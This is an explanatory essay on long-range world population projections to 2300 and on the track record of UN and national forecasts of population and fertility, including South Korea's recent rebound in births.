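Most projections stop at 2100, but some users need longer ones. Economists who estimate the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide have to look about 300 years ahead to include nearly all of that damage, according to *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Studies of sea-level rise and long-lived infrastructure also extend well beyond this century.

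When projections are carried past 2100, the assumed long-run fertility level matters more than anything else. In *World Population Projections to 2150* (United Nations, 1998), the high and low scenarios differ by about one child per woman. They give 17.5 and 5.6 billion people in 2100, and 27.0 and 3.6 billion in 2150. If every region kept its 1990–1995 birth rates, the population would reach 296 billion by 2150, which shows only that those rates couldn't last.

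In the UN's medium scenario of 1998, world population levelled off at just under 11 billion around 2200 because the UN's demographers assumed that fertility everywhere would settle at replacement level by 2055. They projected 1.6 billion people in China in 2150, whereas the UN now projects 633 million there in 2100. In their next very long projections, published in 2004 and running to 2300, they also kept fertility close to replacement.

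More recent work mostly assumes that fertility stays below replacement. The table shows how quickly a population would eventually halve at four fertility levels, assuming thirty-year generations and a replacement level of 2.1 children per woman.

| Long-run TFR | Size of each generation relative to the last | Time for the population to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95% | about 425 years |
| 1.75 | 83% | about 115 years |
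| 1.5 | 71% | about 60 years |
| 1.2 | 57% | about 37 years |

### Four pathways to 2300

In *Humanity after the peak* (2026), Samir KC, a demographer at IIASA, extends four of the five SSP projections to 2300. As IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) explains, he assumes that countries and education groups gradually converge on a common level of fertility and life expectancy. He leaves out SSP4 because its storyline of lasting inequality would contradict this assumption.

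In SSP2, the central pathway, the population falls by only 2.4 per cent between its peak around 2080 and 2100. It then falls by a further 58 per cent, to about 4.2 billion in 2300. In 23 of the 200 countries, which together have 28 per cent of the world's people in 2100, the population doesn't peak until after 2100.

The projected population in 2300 is about 1 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and more than 15 billion in SSP3. According to IIASA, the highest total is 1.6 times the lowest in 2100 and 16 times the lowest in 2300. The 2100 ratio doesn't match the totals that KC and colleagues published in 2024, where SSP3's 14.5 billion is almost twice SSP1's 7.4 billion. IIASA doesn't explain the discrepancy. With either figure for 2100, the ratio is many times larger by 2300.

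KC also ran the central pathway with long-run fertility of 1.50 and 2.00 children per woman instead of 1.75. The rule that each generation grows or shrinks in proportion to fertility gives a rough idea of the effect. If the three paths separate in 2100 and reach their long-run levels in 2200, the difference between them by 2300 has had about as much effect as four full generations at those levels. Fertility of 2.00 then multiplies the total of 4.2 billion by about (2.00/1.75)⁴, or 1.7, giving around 7 billion. Fertility of 1.50 multiplies it by about 0.54, giving a little over 2 billion. These are estimates from the rule, not KC's results, but they show that a difference of half a child per woman can mean a threefold difference in population by 2300.

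In *Probabilistic population forecasting* (2023), the statisticians Raftery and Ševčíková used simulations instead of storylines. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* reports their median projection as 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. The range for 2300 is 2 to 26 billion. In their projections, world fertility falls steadily until 2250, and each country then settles at its own level below replacement. Their median for 2100 is 0.9 billion above the UN's latest projection, so the same method with newer data would probably give lower figures for the later dates too.

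Raftery and Ševčíková put the chance that world fertility will be below replacement at 90 per cent for 2250 and also for 2300, which is very confident for a forecast more than two centuries ahead. In the UN's version of the model, which they helped to develop, the average of countries' long-run fertility levels can't exceed 2.1 children per woman. If they kept that limit, part of the 90 per cent comes from a modelling rule rather than from evidence about the twenty-third century.

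### When fertility returns to replacement

All these central projections assume that low fertility lasts. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, also ask what would happen if it didn't. They start from the UN's 2022 projections for 2100, omitting migration. Every five years after 2100, they move each country's birth rates by 3 per cent towards a chosen level, while life expectancy everywhere rises towards 100 years. They attach no probabilities to the results.

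If world fertility falls to 1.2 children per woman, roughly East Asia's recent level, and stays there, the population falls below 1 billion in 2340 and below 500 million in 2380. At 1.5, about the level in Europe, it falls below 1 billion around 2400. Raising life expectancy to 120 makes little difference, because longer lives do not increase the number of mothers. With fertility at 1.2, there would eventually be 150 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, three times the ratio in Japan in 2019.

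In a second set of projections, Spears and colleagues let fertility return to replacement level. If the return begins in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If it begins in 2175, the population settles at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen before the recovery. The later return leaves a smaller population because there are fewer potential parents by then, and replacement-level fertility would only hold the population at its new size. Growing from 4 billion back to 8 billion would take about a century at 2.6 children per woman, assuming thirty-year generations.

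## How accurate have forecasts of total population been?

Most UN forecasts of world population made since the late 1950s have been within a few per cent of the actual figure, even 30 or 40 years ahead. Earlier world forecasts were much less accurate, and forecasts for single countries still are.

### Forecasts before 1958

In 1920 the American scientists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to past US censuses. This is an S-shaped curve in which growth speeds up, then slows and levels off at a fixed ceiling. Their forecasts stayed close to the census counts for thirty years, and the one for 1950, about 149 million, was within 2 per cent. But their ceiling was 197 million, which the US population passed in the late 1960s. It is now about 340 million.

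In 1945 the demographer Frank Notestein, one of the founders of the theory of the demographic transition, forecast 3.3 billion people for 2000. The actual number was nearly twice that. Forecasters in the 1940s and 1950s generally underestimated how fast death rates would fall, according to the demographer Nico Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*

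The UN's first forecast, from 1951, was also poor. It kept birth and death rates at their 1946–48 levels, and it started from too low a population because nobody knew how many people lived in China. After the Chinese census of 1953, the UN had to add 100 million to its figure for China. Its third forecast, published in 1958, was much more accurate.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1958 the UN projected a population of 6.28 billion for 2000. In 1998 it put the figure for 2000 at 6.06 billion, which makes the earlier projection 3.6 per cent too high. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares this projection with the UN's later forecasts for the same year. All the forecasts were too high, by amounts ranging from 1 per cent for one made in 1996 to 7 per cent for one made in 1968.

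The Council gives an average error of 2.8 per cent. Rodolfo Bulatao, who co-edited its report, writes in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* that 11 world forecasts made since 1957 missed the population of 2000 by an average of 2.6 per cent, and that all but one came within 4 per cent. Both averages make forecasting look a little more accurate than it is, because they include forecasts made only a few years before 2000.

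Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares editions of the UN's projections from 1968 onwards with more recent estimates. Most projections were within 1 or 2 per cent, and none was more than 5 per cent out. The 1968 edition projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the actual population was 4.44 billion.

That seems to conflict with the Council's error of 7 per cent for the 1968 forecast. Much of the difference arises because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000, to about 6.15 billion in its 2022 edition. Against that figure, the 1968 forecast was a little over 5 per cent too high and the 1958 forecast about 2 per cent too high.

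Keilman examined 12 sets of UN projections made between 1951 and 1988 and found that they became more accurate over time, partly because the UN had better figures for starting populations. The National Research Council also found improvement in the 1950s and 1960s, but little more from the 1970s on. Later forecasts for 2000 were closer mainly because they covered fewer years.

### Errors for single countries

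The National Research Council also checked country projections from nine forecasts made between 1972 and 1994 by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau. The table gives the average size of the errors it found, whether the projections were too high or too low. Errors at zero years are errors in the starting population.

| Years ahead | Average error for a country | Average error for the world |
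|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 3.3% |

The last figure for the world comes from a single forecast, the UN's of 1973, so it is weak evidence of how fast world errors grow after 25 years. The country errors grow steadily, by about 2.5 percentage points every five years. Some errors were much larger than these averages. Of the country projections made 30 years ahead, one in ten was more than 30 per cent too high, and another one in ten was more than 20 per cent too low.

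Errors were smallest in the industrial countries, which have better data and lower birth and death rates. They were largest in the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year projections were wrong by almost 25 per cent on average. Much of that error came from migration, such as the sudden flow of workers to the oil states. Projections for Latin America and the Caribbean tended to be clearly too high, while 30-year projections for sub-Saharan Africa were slightly too low on average.

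Forecasts have also been less accurate for small countries. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people but only 4 per cent for those with at least 100 million. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and a wave of migrants big enough to change Kuwait's population greatly would have little effect on India's. Wars and other upheavals make forecasts especially inaccurate. About two dozen countries, including Kuwait, Lebanon and Liberia, had an abrupt change in population growth between 1970 and 2000, and projections for such countries had two to three times the usual error.

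### Why world totals do better

One reason is that most of the people in a medium-term forecast are already alive. At the life expectancies of the late 1990s, most people alive at any date would live another three or four decades. The World Bank projected in 1998 that about half of the people then living would still be alive in 2050, when they would make up a third of the world's population. So a forecaster can badly misjudge births and still get much of the total right.

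Demographers' methods have improved forecasts of the world total far more than forecasts for single countries. If forecasters had just assumed that each country's recent growth rate would stay constant, their error for the world after 20 years would have been almost nine times as large as it actually was. Their errors for single countries would have been only about one and a half times as large.

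The other main reason is that errors for individual countries cancel in the world total. The UN's 1984 forecast, which started from 1980 populations, had an average error of 10.7 per cent for a country after 20 years, but an error of 1.1 per cent for the world. The table shows Bulatao's figures for four large countries, converted into millions of people using the world population of 6.06 billion that he took as correct for 2000.

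| Country | Error in projected population for 2000 | Largest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | +49 million | Starting population too high |
| India | −48 million | Too few births projected |
| China | −21 million | Too few births projected |
| United States | −10 million | Too little immigration projected |
| All other countries | about +97 million | Various |
| World | about +67 million | |

The errors for Nigeria and India are almost equal and opposite, but they have unrelated causes. Demographers had long overestimated Nigeria's population, and its 1991 census counted 88 million people instead of the 123 million they had expected. In India, they expected births to fall more sharply than they did. Bulatao warns that such errors cancel largely by chance, so future world forecasts could become less accurate even if country forecasts don't.

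Some errors cancel out more reliably. Migration errors, such as expecting too few people to move from Mexico to the United States, don't affect the world total. Errors in births and deaths also tend to offset each other, because when a country develops faster than expected, its birth and death rates both fall faster too. In Bulatao's country projections, the two errors had opposite effects on population about 60 per cent of the time.

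Bulatao's formula separates these errors. Let $P_t$ be the actual population after $t$ years, and let $b$, $d$ and $m$ be the average yearly rates of births, deaths and net migration per person. An asterisk marks the forecast value. Then

$$\frac{P_t^*}{P_t} = \frac{P_0^*}{P_0}\; e^{(b^*-b)t}\; e^{-(d^*-d)t}\; e^{(m^*-m)t}$$

The first fraction is the error in the starting population. For the world as a whole, the migration term equals 1.

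The UN's celebrated 1958 forecast came close to the right total partly because two large errors offset each other. Keilman calculates that from 1950 to 1990 the forecast birth rate was too high by an average of 5.5 per thousand people a year, and the forecast death rate by 7.0 per thousand. Over 40 years, the error in births alone would have made the population about 25 per cent too large, since $e^{0.0055 \times 40} \approx 1.25$. The error in deaths alone would have made it about 24 per cent too small.

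Similar errors can also cancel out within one country's total and still matter to planners. In projections for Europe and Northern America made 15 years ahead, the UN expected 12 per cent too many children under five and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 or over, because it overestimated births and underestimated how long people would live. A government that checked only the total would have missed both errors, but planning from these projections would have led it to build too many nurseries and too few care homes.

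The average error in forecasts of world population rose from 0.3 per cent for 1990 to 2.0 per cent for 2000. Errors for individual countries had not clearly grown, after allowing for the length of the forecast, but more of them were in the same direction, so they cancelled out less in the world total. This was mainly because birth rates had fallen faster than expected in several large countries.

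### How the UN's figure for 2100 has moved

The editions since 2010, when the standard series first reached 2100 for every country, show how much the UN's demographers have changed their minds.

| UN edition | Projected world population in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1 billion |
| 2012 | 10.9 billion |
| 2015 | 11.2 billion |
| 2017 | 11.2 billion |
| 2019 | 10.9 billion |
| 2022 | just under 10.4 billion |
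| 2024 | 10.2 billion |

Newsday's *UN sees even higher world population by 2050* gives the first two figures. The United Nations' *World population projected to reach 9.7 billion by 2050* (2015) and *World population projected to reach 9.8 billion in 2050* (2017) both give 11.2 billion. Our World in Data gives 10.9 billion for the 2019 edition and, for the 2022 edition, a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline by 2100.

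The jump of 800 million between the 2010 and 2012 editions came mainly from Africa. According to UN News' *World population projected to reach 9.6 billion by 2050* (2013), the UN raised its estimates of current fertility by more than 5 per cent in 15 high-fertility sub-Saharan countries. In some, fertility seemed to have risen, and in others the earlier estimate had been too low. PRB adds that much of the new information came from recent surveys. In the same edition, the UN probably also began to assume lower long-run fertility in some countries, which alone would have reduced the total.

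The United Nations' population projection for 2100 has fallen three times in a row since 2017. In announcing the latest edition, the United Nations (2024) says that the population in 2100 will be about 700 million smaller than it expected a decade earlier, and that birth rates in some countries are even lower than it had anticipated. The 700 million is the drop from the 2012 edition's 10.9 billion, and the drop from the 2015 and 2017 editions is 1 billion.

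If the UN's demographers made the best use of what they knew, each revision should be about as likely to go up as down. Three falls in a row would then happen one time in eight, so they are weak evidence that the current figure is still too high. The size of the revisions is more informative. Within 14 years the central figure rose by 1.1 billion and then fell by 1.0 billion. Each change was nearly as large as the 1.2 billion gap between the current central figure and either end of its 95 per cent interval.

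### More people now, fewer in 2100

While the UN was lowering its projection for 2100, it was also raising its estimate of the current population. O'Sullivan (2024), in *World population revised upwards again*, an article for The Overpopulation Project, notes that the UN's 2024 edition puts the population in mid-2024 at 8,162 million. The 2022 edition had projected 8,119 million for that date, 43 million fewer, and the 2010 edition's projection was 226 million below the 2024 figure.

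The second gap is 2.8 per cent after only 14 years, more than twice the average error that the National Research Council found in world forecasts 15 years ahead. This forecast was too low, whereas the UN's forecasts for 2000 were too high, which is a reason not to assume that UN forecasts will be too high because older ones were.

Between 1951 and 1996, the UN revised its published estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times, thirteen of them upward. O'Sullivan observes that in countries without good birth records, large corrections to fertility estimates often come a decade late. By then the missed children are at school, and the UN has to add them to its estimates for every year since they were born.

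Countries with good birth registration can detect falling fertility much sooner than those without it. The UN can therefore learn in the same two years that people in one group of countries had more children in the past than it thought, and that people in another group are having fewer now. The first finding raises its estimate of the current population, and the second lowers its forecast.

O'Sullivan finds this combination suspicious. She calls the extra 43 million a 30 per cent error, because the UN had expected the population to grow by 144 million between 2022 and 2024. But as she notes, the 2024 edition spreads the extra people over about four decades, at roughly a million a year, so nearly all of the discrepancy is an error in the starting population.

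An error in the estimate of today's population grows only in proportion to the population, so an extra 43 million people today become about 54 million in 2100. In the UN's scenarios, half a child fewer per woman lowers the 2100 population by about 3.2 billion, so a reduction of roughly 0.01 children per woman would offset those 54 million. The UN can therefore raise its estimate for today and lower its projection for 2100 without contradicting itself.

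Her other, stronger objection is that the UN assumes fertility has recently fallen in countries where it won't have good data for years, and projects forward from that fall. The 2012 edition shows that the UN can be wrong about this in Africa, and an error in fertility, unlike one in the starting population, compounds. But recent surveys in Nigeria found lower fertility than demographers had assumed, so late data don't always push the forecast up.

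### No forecast has been tested over 75 years

Nobody has yet been able to check a world forecast made with the cohort-component method 75 years after its publication. The UN published its first world forecast more than 75 years ago, but that forecast stopped at 1980. The evaluation of the 1958 forecast stops at 2000, and the longest forecast in the National Research Council's evaluation covers about 40 years.

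The eleven forecasts are also closer to one test repeated at different lead times than to eleven separate tests. All of them were for the same year, and several covered much the same decades, so the same unexpected events affected their accuracy.

A forecast for 2100 also depends much more on births than those forecasts did. The population of 2000 was relatively easy to predict because many of the people in it had already been born, but most people now alive will have died by 2100. In the Council's analysis of country projections, errors in fertility alone accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in errors after five years and 27 per cent after thirty. The 2010 edition's figures can be checked after 75 years, in 2085.

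## How accurate have forecasts of birth rates been?

Forecasters have done much worse on birth rates than on the world's total population. In the 1930s and 1940s they did not expect the baby boom, and once it came they expected high fertility to last. For years they forecast a recovery in East Asia while fertility there kept falling. In parts of Africa, they expected fertility to fall faster than it did.

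### The baby boom and the fall after it

American fertility had been falling for more than a century when the Depression began, and by the mid-1930s the TFR was only a little above two. Warren Thompson and Pascal Whelpton, the leading American population forecasters of the time, saw this as a continuation of that decline and expected the US population to stop growing before the end of the century. But the TFR rose to about 3.7 in 1957.

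Part of the rise was due to timing. Couples who had put off having children during the Depression and the war had them afterwards, while younger couples married early and started families at once. American women born in the early 1930s ended up with about 3.2 children each, half a child fewer than the peak TFR but still about one child more than forecasters had thought likely.

By 1976 the TFR had fallen to about 1.7, which forecasters had also failed to predict. Official forecasters have often assumed that the TFR will stay close to its current level, even in the long run, as the demographers Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham point out in a paper in Lutz and Goldstein's *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (2004), citing studies of forecasts for the United States, the Netherlands and Norway. Forecasters who assume this will miss every turning point. When a birth rate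 does change, nobody can tell at first whether the change will last, so forecasters tend to adjust late.

Forecasts for the whole world also underestimated the fall in fertility. In 1973 the UN expected world fertility to fall from 4.7 children per woman in the late 1960s to 3.3 in the late 1990s. According to later estimates, it fell from 4.9 to 2.8, a drop 50% larger than the UN had expected.

### Slower decline in Africa

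After that experience, many critics expected the UN's fertility forecasts to remain too high. In the 2000 edition of its projections, the UN assumed a slower fertility decline in the least developed countries than it had in the previous edition. Partly for that reason, it raised its projection for 2050 from 8.9 to 9.3 billion. Duncan and Wilson (2004), in *Global Population Projections*, called the change "highly questionable" and thought the new totals were probably too high.

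The UN's projections of total population were too low. The 2000 edition projected 8.27 billion people for 2030, but according to the UN's current figures, the world passed that number around the beginning of 2026. In 2012 the UN had to raise its fertility estimates for 15 African countries again, which added hundreds of millions of people to its projection for 2100.

Many demographers explained the slow decline by saying that fertility had "stalled" in several African countries, meaning it had stopped falling partway through the transition. Most of the evidence came from comparing successive surveys, and survey errors can easily produce a false stall. If fertility falls by 0.3 children between two surveys and each survey's estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.28. There is then roughly a one in seven chance that the second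 survey will show no fall. An analyst who compares dozens of pairs of surveys will find several stalls that never happened.

Wheldon, Kantorova and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in Transit*, tried to avoid this problem. They used all the data behind the UN's 2024 edition, allowed for the bias and error of each source, and calculated the probability of a stall in each country while its TFR was above 2.1. They found that many of the stalls previously reported in sub-Saharan Africa were probably not real, but they did find some stalls and reversals in every region of the world. All six researchers work for the UN, and their test relies on the UN's estimates, so it can't detect errors in them.

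If many of the stalls were false, part of the 2012 increase corrected a mistaken estimate of African fertility rather than reflecting a real change in its trend. It is hard to say how large that part was. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their past fertility estimates for sub-Saharan countries are model projections, because recent censuses are lacking. Forecasts for those countries therefore can't be checked against firm data.

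### Very low fertility in East Asia

Duncan and Wilson were right about East Asia. The UN's 2000 edition assumed that fertility would rise considerably in South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, and from 1.8 to 1.9 children per woman in China. Duncan and Wilson saw no sign of a recovery in any country where fertility was already very low, and thought it "heroic" to assume one. By 2024 the UN put China's fertility at around one child per woman.

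The UN's current statistical model would also have wrongly predicted a rise in fertility where it was already very low. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, fitted the model to data up to 2006 and ran it forward fifteen years. It predicted rises in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, the four populations that started with a total fertility rate below 1.2, but fertility fell in all of them. Two other models that Ciganda and colleagues had built also predicted rises.

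The expectation of recovery was based mostly on Europe, where fertility rose in many countries in the 2000s as women stopped delaying births so much. Most of those recoveries have since ended. By 2006, the TFR had fallen below 1.5 in 55 countries and territories. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has fallen below 1.5 again.

### South Korea

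Statistics Korea, the national statistical office, also expected a recovery. The table sets some of its projections, and the UN's latest, beside what happened.

| Projection | What it gave | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics Korea, 2010–2060 | TFR of 1.37 in 2022 (low variant 1.00) | 0.78 |
| Statistics Korea, 2010–2060 | 450,000 births in 2022 (low variant 320,000) | 249,000 |
| Statistics Korea, 2015–2065 | 411,000 births in 2022 (low variant 351,000) | 249,000 |
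| Statistics Korea, 2021 edition | Lowest TFR, 0.7, in 2024 | Lowest TFR so far, 0.72, in 2023 |
| Statistics Korea, 2023 edition | TFR falls through 2025, passes 1.0 after 2036 | 0.75 in 2024, 0.80 in 2025 |
| UN, 2024 edition | TFR of 1.0 by mid-century, 1.3 by 2100 | 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026 |

Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* gives the projections for 2022. The 2010–2060 edition's forecast of births for that year was 81 per cent too high. The 2015–2065 edition's forecast was still 65 per cent too high, although it looked only seven years ahead, and its low variant was further from the outcome than the older edition's low variant.

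One reason for the miss is that far fewer South Koreans were marrying, and most births there are to married couples. *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications* (Lee, 2026) separates the effects of the number of women, the share who are married, and the birth rates of married and unmarried women. Births to mothers aged 25 to 44 fell by 18,398 in 2023, and the decline in the share of women aged 25 to 34 who were married accounts for 11,249 of that.

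Statistics Korea eventually stopped forecasting an early recovery. Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'* reports that the office had forecast a low of 0.7 in 2024, which was nearly right. Its next projections came out in December 2023, when fertility was at its lowest. Asia News Network's *Half of Koreans could be over 65 by 2072* reports that they showed the total fertility rate falling through 2025, and Daum's *Population forecast to drop below 50 million by 2033* reports that they showed it passing 1.0 only after 2036.

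Instead, births in South Korea began to rise in 2024. The country had 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, 14.3 per cent more than a year earlier and the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports a TFR of 0.95 for September alone.

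The UN projects that South Korea's fertility rate will rise from 0.7 to 1.0 children per woman by the middle of the century, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink*. If the rise were steady, the rate would reach 0.9 only around 2040. So after years of forecasts that were much too high, the latest ones have so far been too low.

It is too early to say whether the recovery will last. Lee finds that in 2024 higher birth rates among married women in their thirties added 14,465 births, while a further drop in the share of women who were married reduced births by 8,532. In 2025 more than half of the increase came from higher birth rates at ages 35 to 39. These women appear to be having children they had postponed, partly because the pandemic delayed weddings, and such a rise ends once they have caught up. The number of women aged 30 to 34 is also growing, and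 should continue to until at least 2030. This raises the number of births but has little effect on the TFR.

Marriages, which lead births by about two years, have begun to fall. There were 11.7 per cent fewer in September 2026 than a year earlier. Kim Hyun-dong's *Births up 14.3% in January–September, a record* (2026), a Korean-language report for the news site iNews24, attributes much of this to an unusually high figure the year before and to the autumn holiday, which left fewer days to register a marriage. Over the third quarter as a whole, marriages fell by only 0.8 per cent.

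South Korea's five-year average fertility rate has not risen yet. It was about 0.77 births per woman for 2021–2025, down from about 1.0 for the previous five years. In the UN's model, a recovery requires two successive rises in the five-year average, so South Korea probably can't qualify until the 2030s.

Even a large recovery in fertility would not prevent a steep fall in South Korea's population. The Korea Times (2025) reports projections by a Korean research institute that follow the official forecast to 2072 and then hold the total fertility rate constant. In the most optimistic projection, the rate stays at 1.34 and the population still drops from 51.7 million to 15.7 million by 2125.

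### How large the errors have been

Forecasts are least accurate at turning points, so those cases make forecasters look less accurate than they usually are. Keilman and Pham compared TFR outcomes up to 2000 with the forecasts that the statistical offices of four Nordic countries had published since about 1970. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors, in children per woman. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average error.

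| Country | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Denmark | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Finland | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Forecasts for Norway and Sweden were less accurate because Norwegian fertility fell steeply in the early 1970s and Swedish fertility rose and fell sharply around 1990. The figures include high and low variants as well as central forecasts, since the offices rarely stated which variant they thought most likely. Including all the variants makes the Swedish errors look about 10 per cent larger.

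Keilman and Pham also studied forecasts for 14 European countries, where the average error was about 0.3 children per woman after 15 years and 0.4 after 25. The National Research Council found larger errors for countries worldwide, averaging 0.4 after 5 years, 0.6 after 15 and 0.8 after 25.

Hardly any official fertility forecasts are old enough to test over fifty years. Keilman and Pham therefore fitted a statistical model to Nordic birth rates from 1900 to 2000 and used it to calculate prediction intervals for 2050. For Norway, the 67 per cent interval runs from 1.24 to 2.25 children per woman, and the 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 2.96.

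Keilman and Pham's intervals are very wide compared with the UN's. In the 2011 version of the UN's model, the 80 per cent interval for Italy ninety years ahead was about 0.6 children wide. A long record that includes the baby boom allows for larger surprises than one that begins after a country's fertility decline has ended. But Keilman and Pham's intervals are uncertain. When they started the data in 1945 instead of 1900, Norway's 95 per cent interval became 1.4 children narrower and Sweden's 1.2 children wider.

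Ciganda and colleagues tested the UN's model on 144 countries and territories, using fifteen-year forecasts starting in 1995, 2000 and 2006. The median error was 0.17 children per woman, lower than that of the official forecasts. However, the model had an advantage in this comparison because its designers already knew how fertility had changed in the earlier test years.

The errors also depended on the starting level of fertility. Where it was below 1.5, the model's forecasts were too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years of the test. Where it was at or above the replacement level of 2.1, they were too low by 0.09. Where it was between 1.5 and 2.1, nearly 20 per cent of outcomes were below the model's 80 per cent interval, compared with the expected 10 per cent.

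Puerto Rico is an extreme example. Its TFR fell from 2.1 in 2000 to 0.9 in 2021. In *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico*, Rosario Santos, Mattei and Pericchi Guerra (2023) used the UN's type of model to project the rate from 2000, and the recorded rate was below the model's 95 per cent interval after 2014. When they refitted the model using only 17 places with very low fertility, the interval was wide enough to contain the whole decline. That version relied on hindsight, however, because Puerto Rico was at replacement level in 2000 and nobody would have had a reason to group it with those places.

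### Do more complex methods do better?

*Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility* (Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä, 2018) compared 20 methods, in 162 variants, for predicting how many children women partway through their childbearing years would eventually have. Only four methods were consistently more accurate than the simplest forecast, which assumed that birth rates would stay at their current level. Among those four, complex Bayesian models did no better than simple extrapolation, as *Synergy in fertility forecasting* (2020) notes in its review of the results.

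That is easier than forecasting the TFR for 2050 because many of the women's children have already been born, so it is a weaker test of a forecasting method.

The test by Ciganda and colleagues is closer to what the UN has to do, and in it some more complex models did better than simple extrapolation. Extending each country's own recent trend gave a typical error of 12.6 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the UN's model. A neural network trained on the records of 230 countries and territories had an error of 8.4 per cent, and a regression made of connected straight lines had almost the same error, 8.3 per cent. The regression predicts future fertility from the current level and the last three yearly changes, and the pattern it found is easy to interpret. Fertility tends to rise slightly from the lowest levels and fall from higher ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning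 from many countries at once and letting the direction of change depend on the level. Ciganda and colleagues did not include a no-change forecast, so we can't tell from their results how much any of these models would have improved on one.

Since 1995, total fertility rates have tended to rise where they were below about 1.5 children per woman and fall where they were above it. In the UN's model, this threshold is about 1.66. Ciganda and colleagues therefore expect very low fertility to spread further than the UN does. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 had a rate below 1.5 in 2023. The UN projects 42 for 2038, and Ciganda and colleagues' neural network projects 58.

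### Births since the 2024 edition

South Korea has so far had more births than the UN's projection implies, but China seems to be having fewer. The UN projects that Chinese fertility will rise slowly, whereas China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 9.54 million births in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025, a fall of 17 per cent. Part of the fall may be temporary, because 2024 was a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider a lucky year for a birth.

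Fertility has also become very low in parts of South-East Asia and Latin America. Zakharova's *Scientists Record First Fall in Birth Rate Below Replacement* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Thailand, Colombia and Chile as examples. It describes *Terra Incognita*, a study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, a doctoral student. The study puts world fertility at about 2.2 children per woman or less and concludes that in 2026 "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" (quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?*, 2026). The UN estimates a rate of 2.25 for 2024 and does not expect it to fall to 2.1 until the late 2040s.

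Part of this disagreement is about the replacement level, which is above 2.1 where many children die. The economist Noah Smith, setting out Fernández-Villaverde's case in Asia Times, puts it at 2.3 for poor countries, where a large share of the world's children are born. If the figure for the world is 2.2, the UN's projected fertility rate would fall below it in the early 2030s, well before reaching 2.1.

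Fernández-Villaverde argues that statistical agencies have repeatedly had to lower their estimates of current fertility in developing countries, and that each correction also means fewer future mothers. In countries without good birth registers, though, the UN has often had to correct its figures upwards. In Ciganda and colleagues' data, 130 countries and territories had a reported total fertility rate for 2023, and the average, weighted by population, was 1.98. The UN's figure for the same places in 2024 was also 1.98. The UN's starting point was therefore about right where there were data, but this comparison doesn't cover births since then or countries that had reported no figure.

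Birth records are too incomplete to settle whether world fertility has fallen below replacement level. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, cite an estimate that civil registers in 194 countries record only 77 per cent of births. They also list three current estimates of world fertility: 2.2 births per woman from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. These estimates differ by about as much as the UN's estimate exceeds replacement level, so Fernández-Villaverde may well be right that fertility has already fallen below it.

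His forecast that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056 is much bolder. Because of population momentum, fertility would have to fall far below replacement within the next few decades for either this forecast or Earth4All's projected peak of 8.6 billion to come true. His forecast is close to the UN's low scenario, in which women have on average half a child fewer than in the medium scenario.

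## What do fertility forecasts assume about society?

People would need to have far fewer children than the UN projects for the world's population to peak as early as Fernández-Villaverde expects. The UN's model cannot directly show whether they will, because it contains no information about how people live. The UN Population Division acknowledges that its fertility projections reflect "an implicit assumption that the conditions facilitating fertility decline will persist".

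It also describes what could make the projections wrong. If child marriage disappears and schooling and family planning spread faster than in the past, fertility could fall faster than in the medium scenario. If the uptake of modern contraception slows, or if people still want, or again want, to marry early and have large families, the projected fertility may be too low. These examples mostly concern countries where families are still large, but the projections depend just as much on whatever keeps families small in Italy or China.

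### What makes families small

Schooling lowers fertility partly by making children cost their parents more. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz summarises an explanation by his colleague John Caldwell. Children at school do less work for the family, and their parents have to pay fees and buy uniforms and stationery. The children also pick up middle-class values, including the idea that parents should have few children and invest heavily in each. Wealth then flows from parents to children instead of from children to parents, and parents no longer gain financially from a large family.

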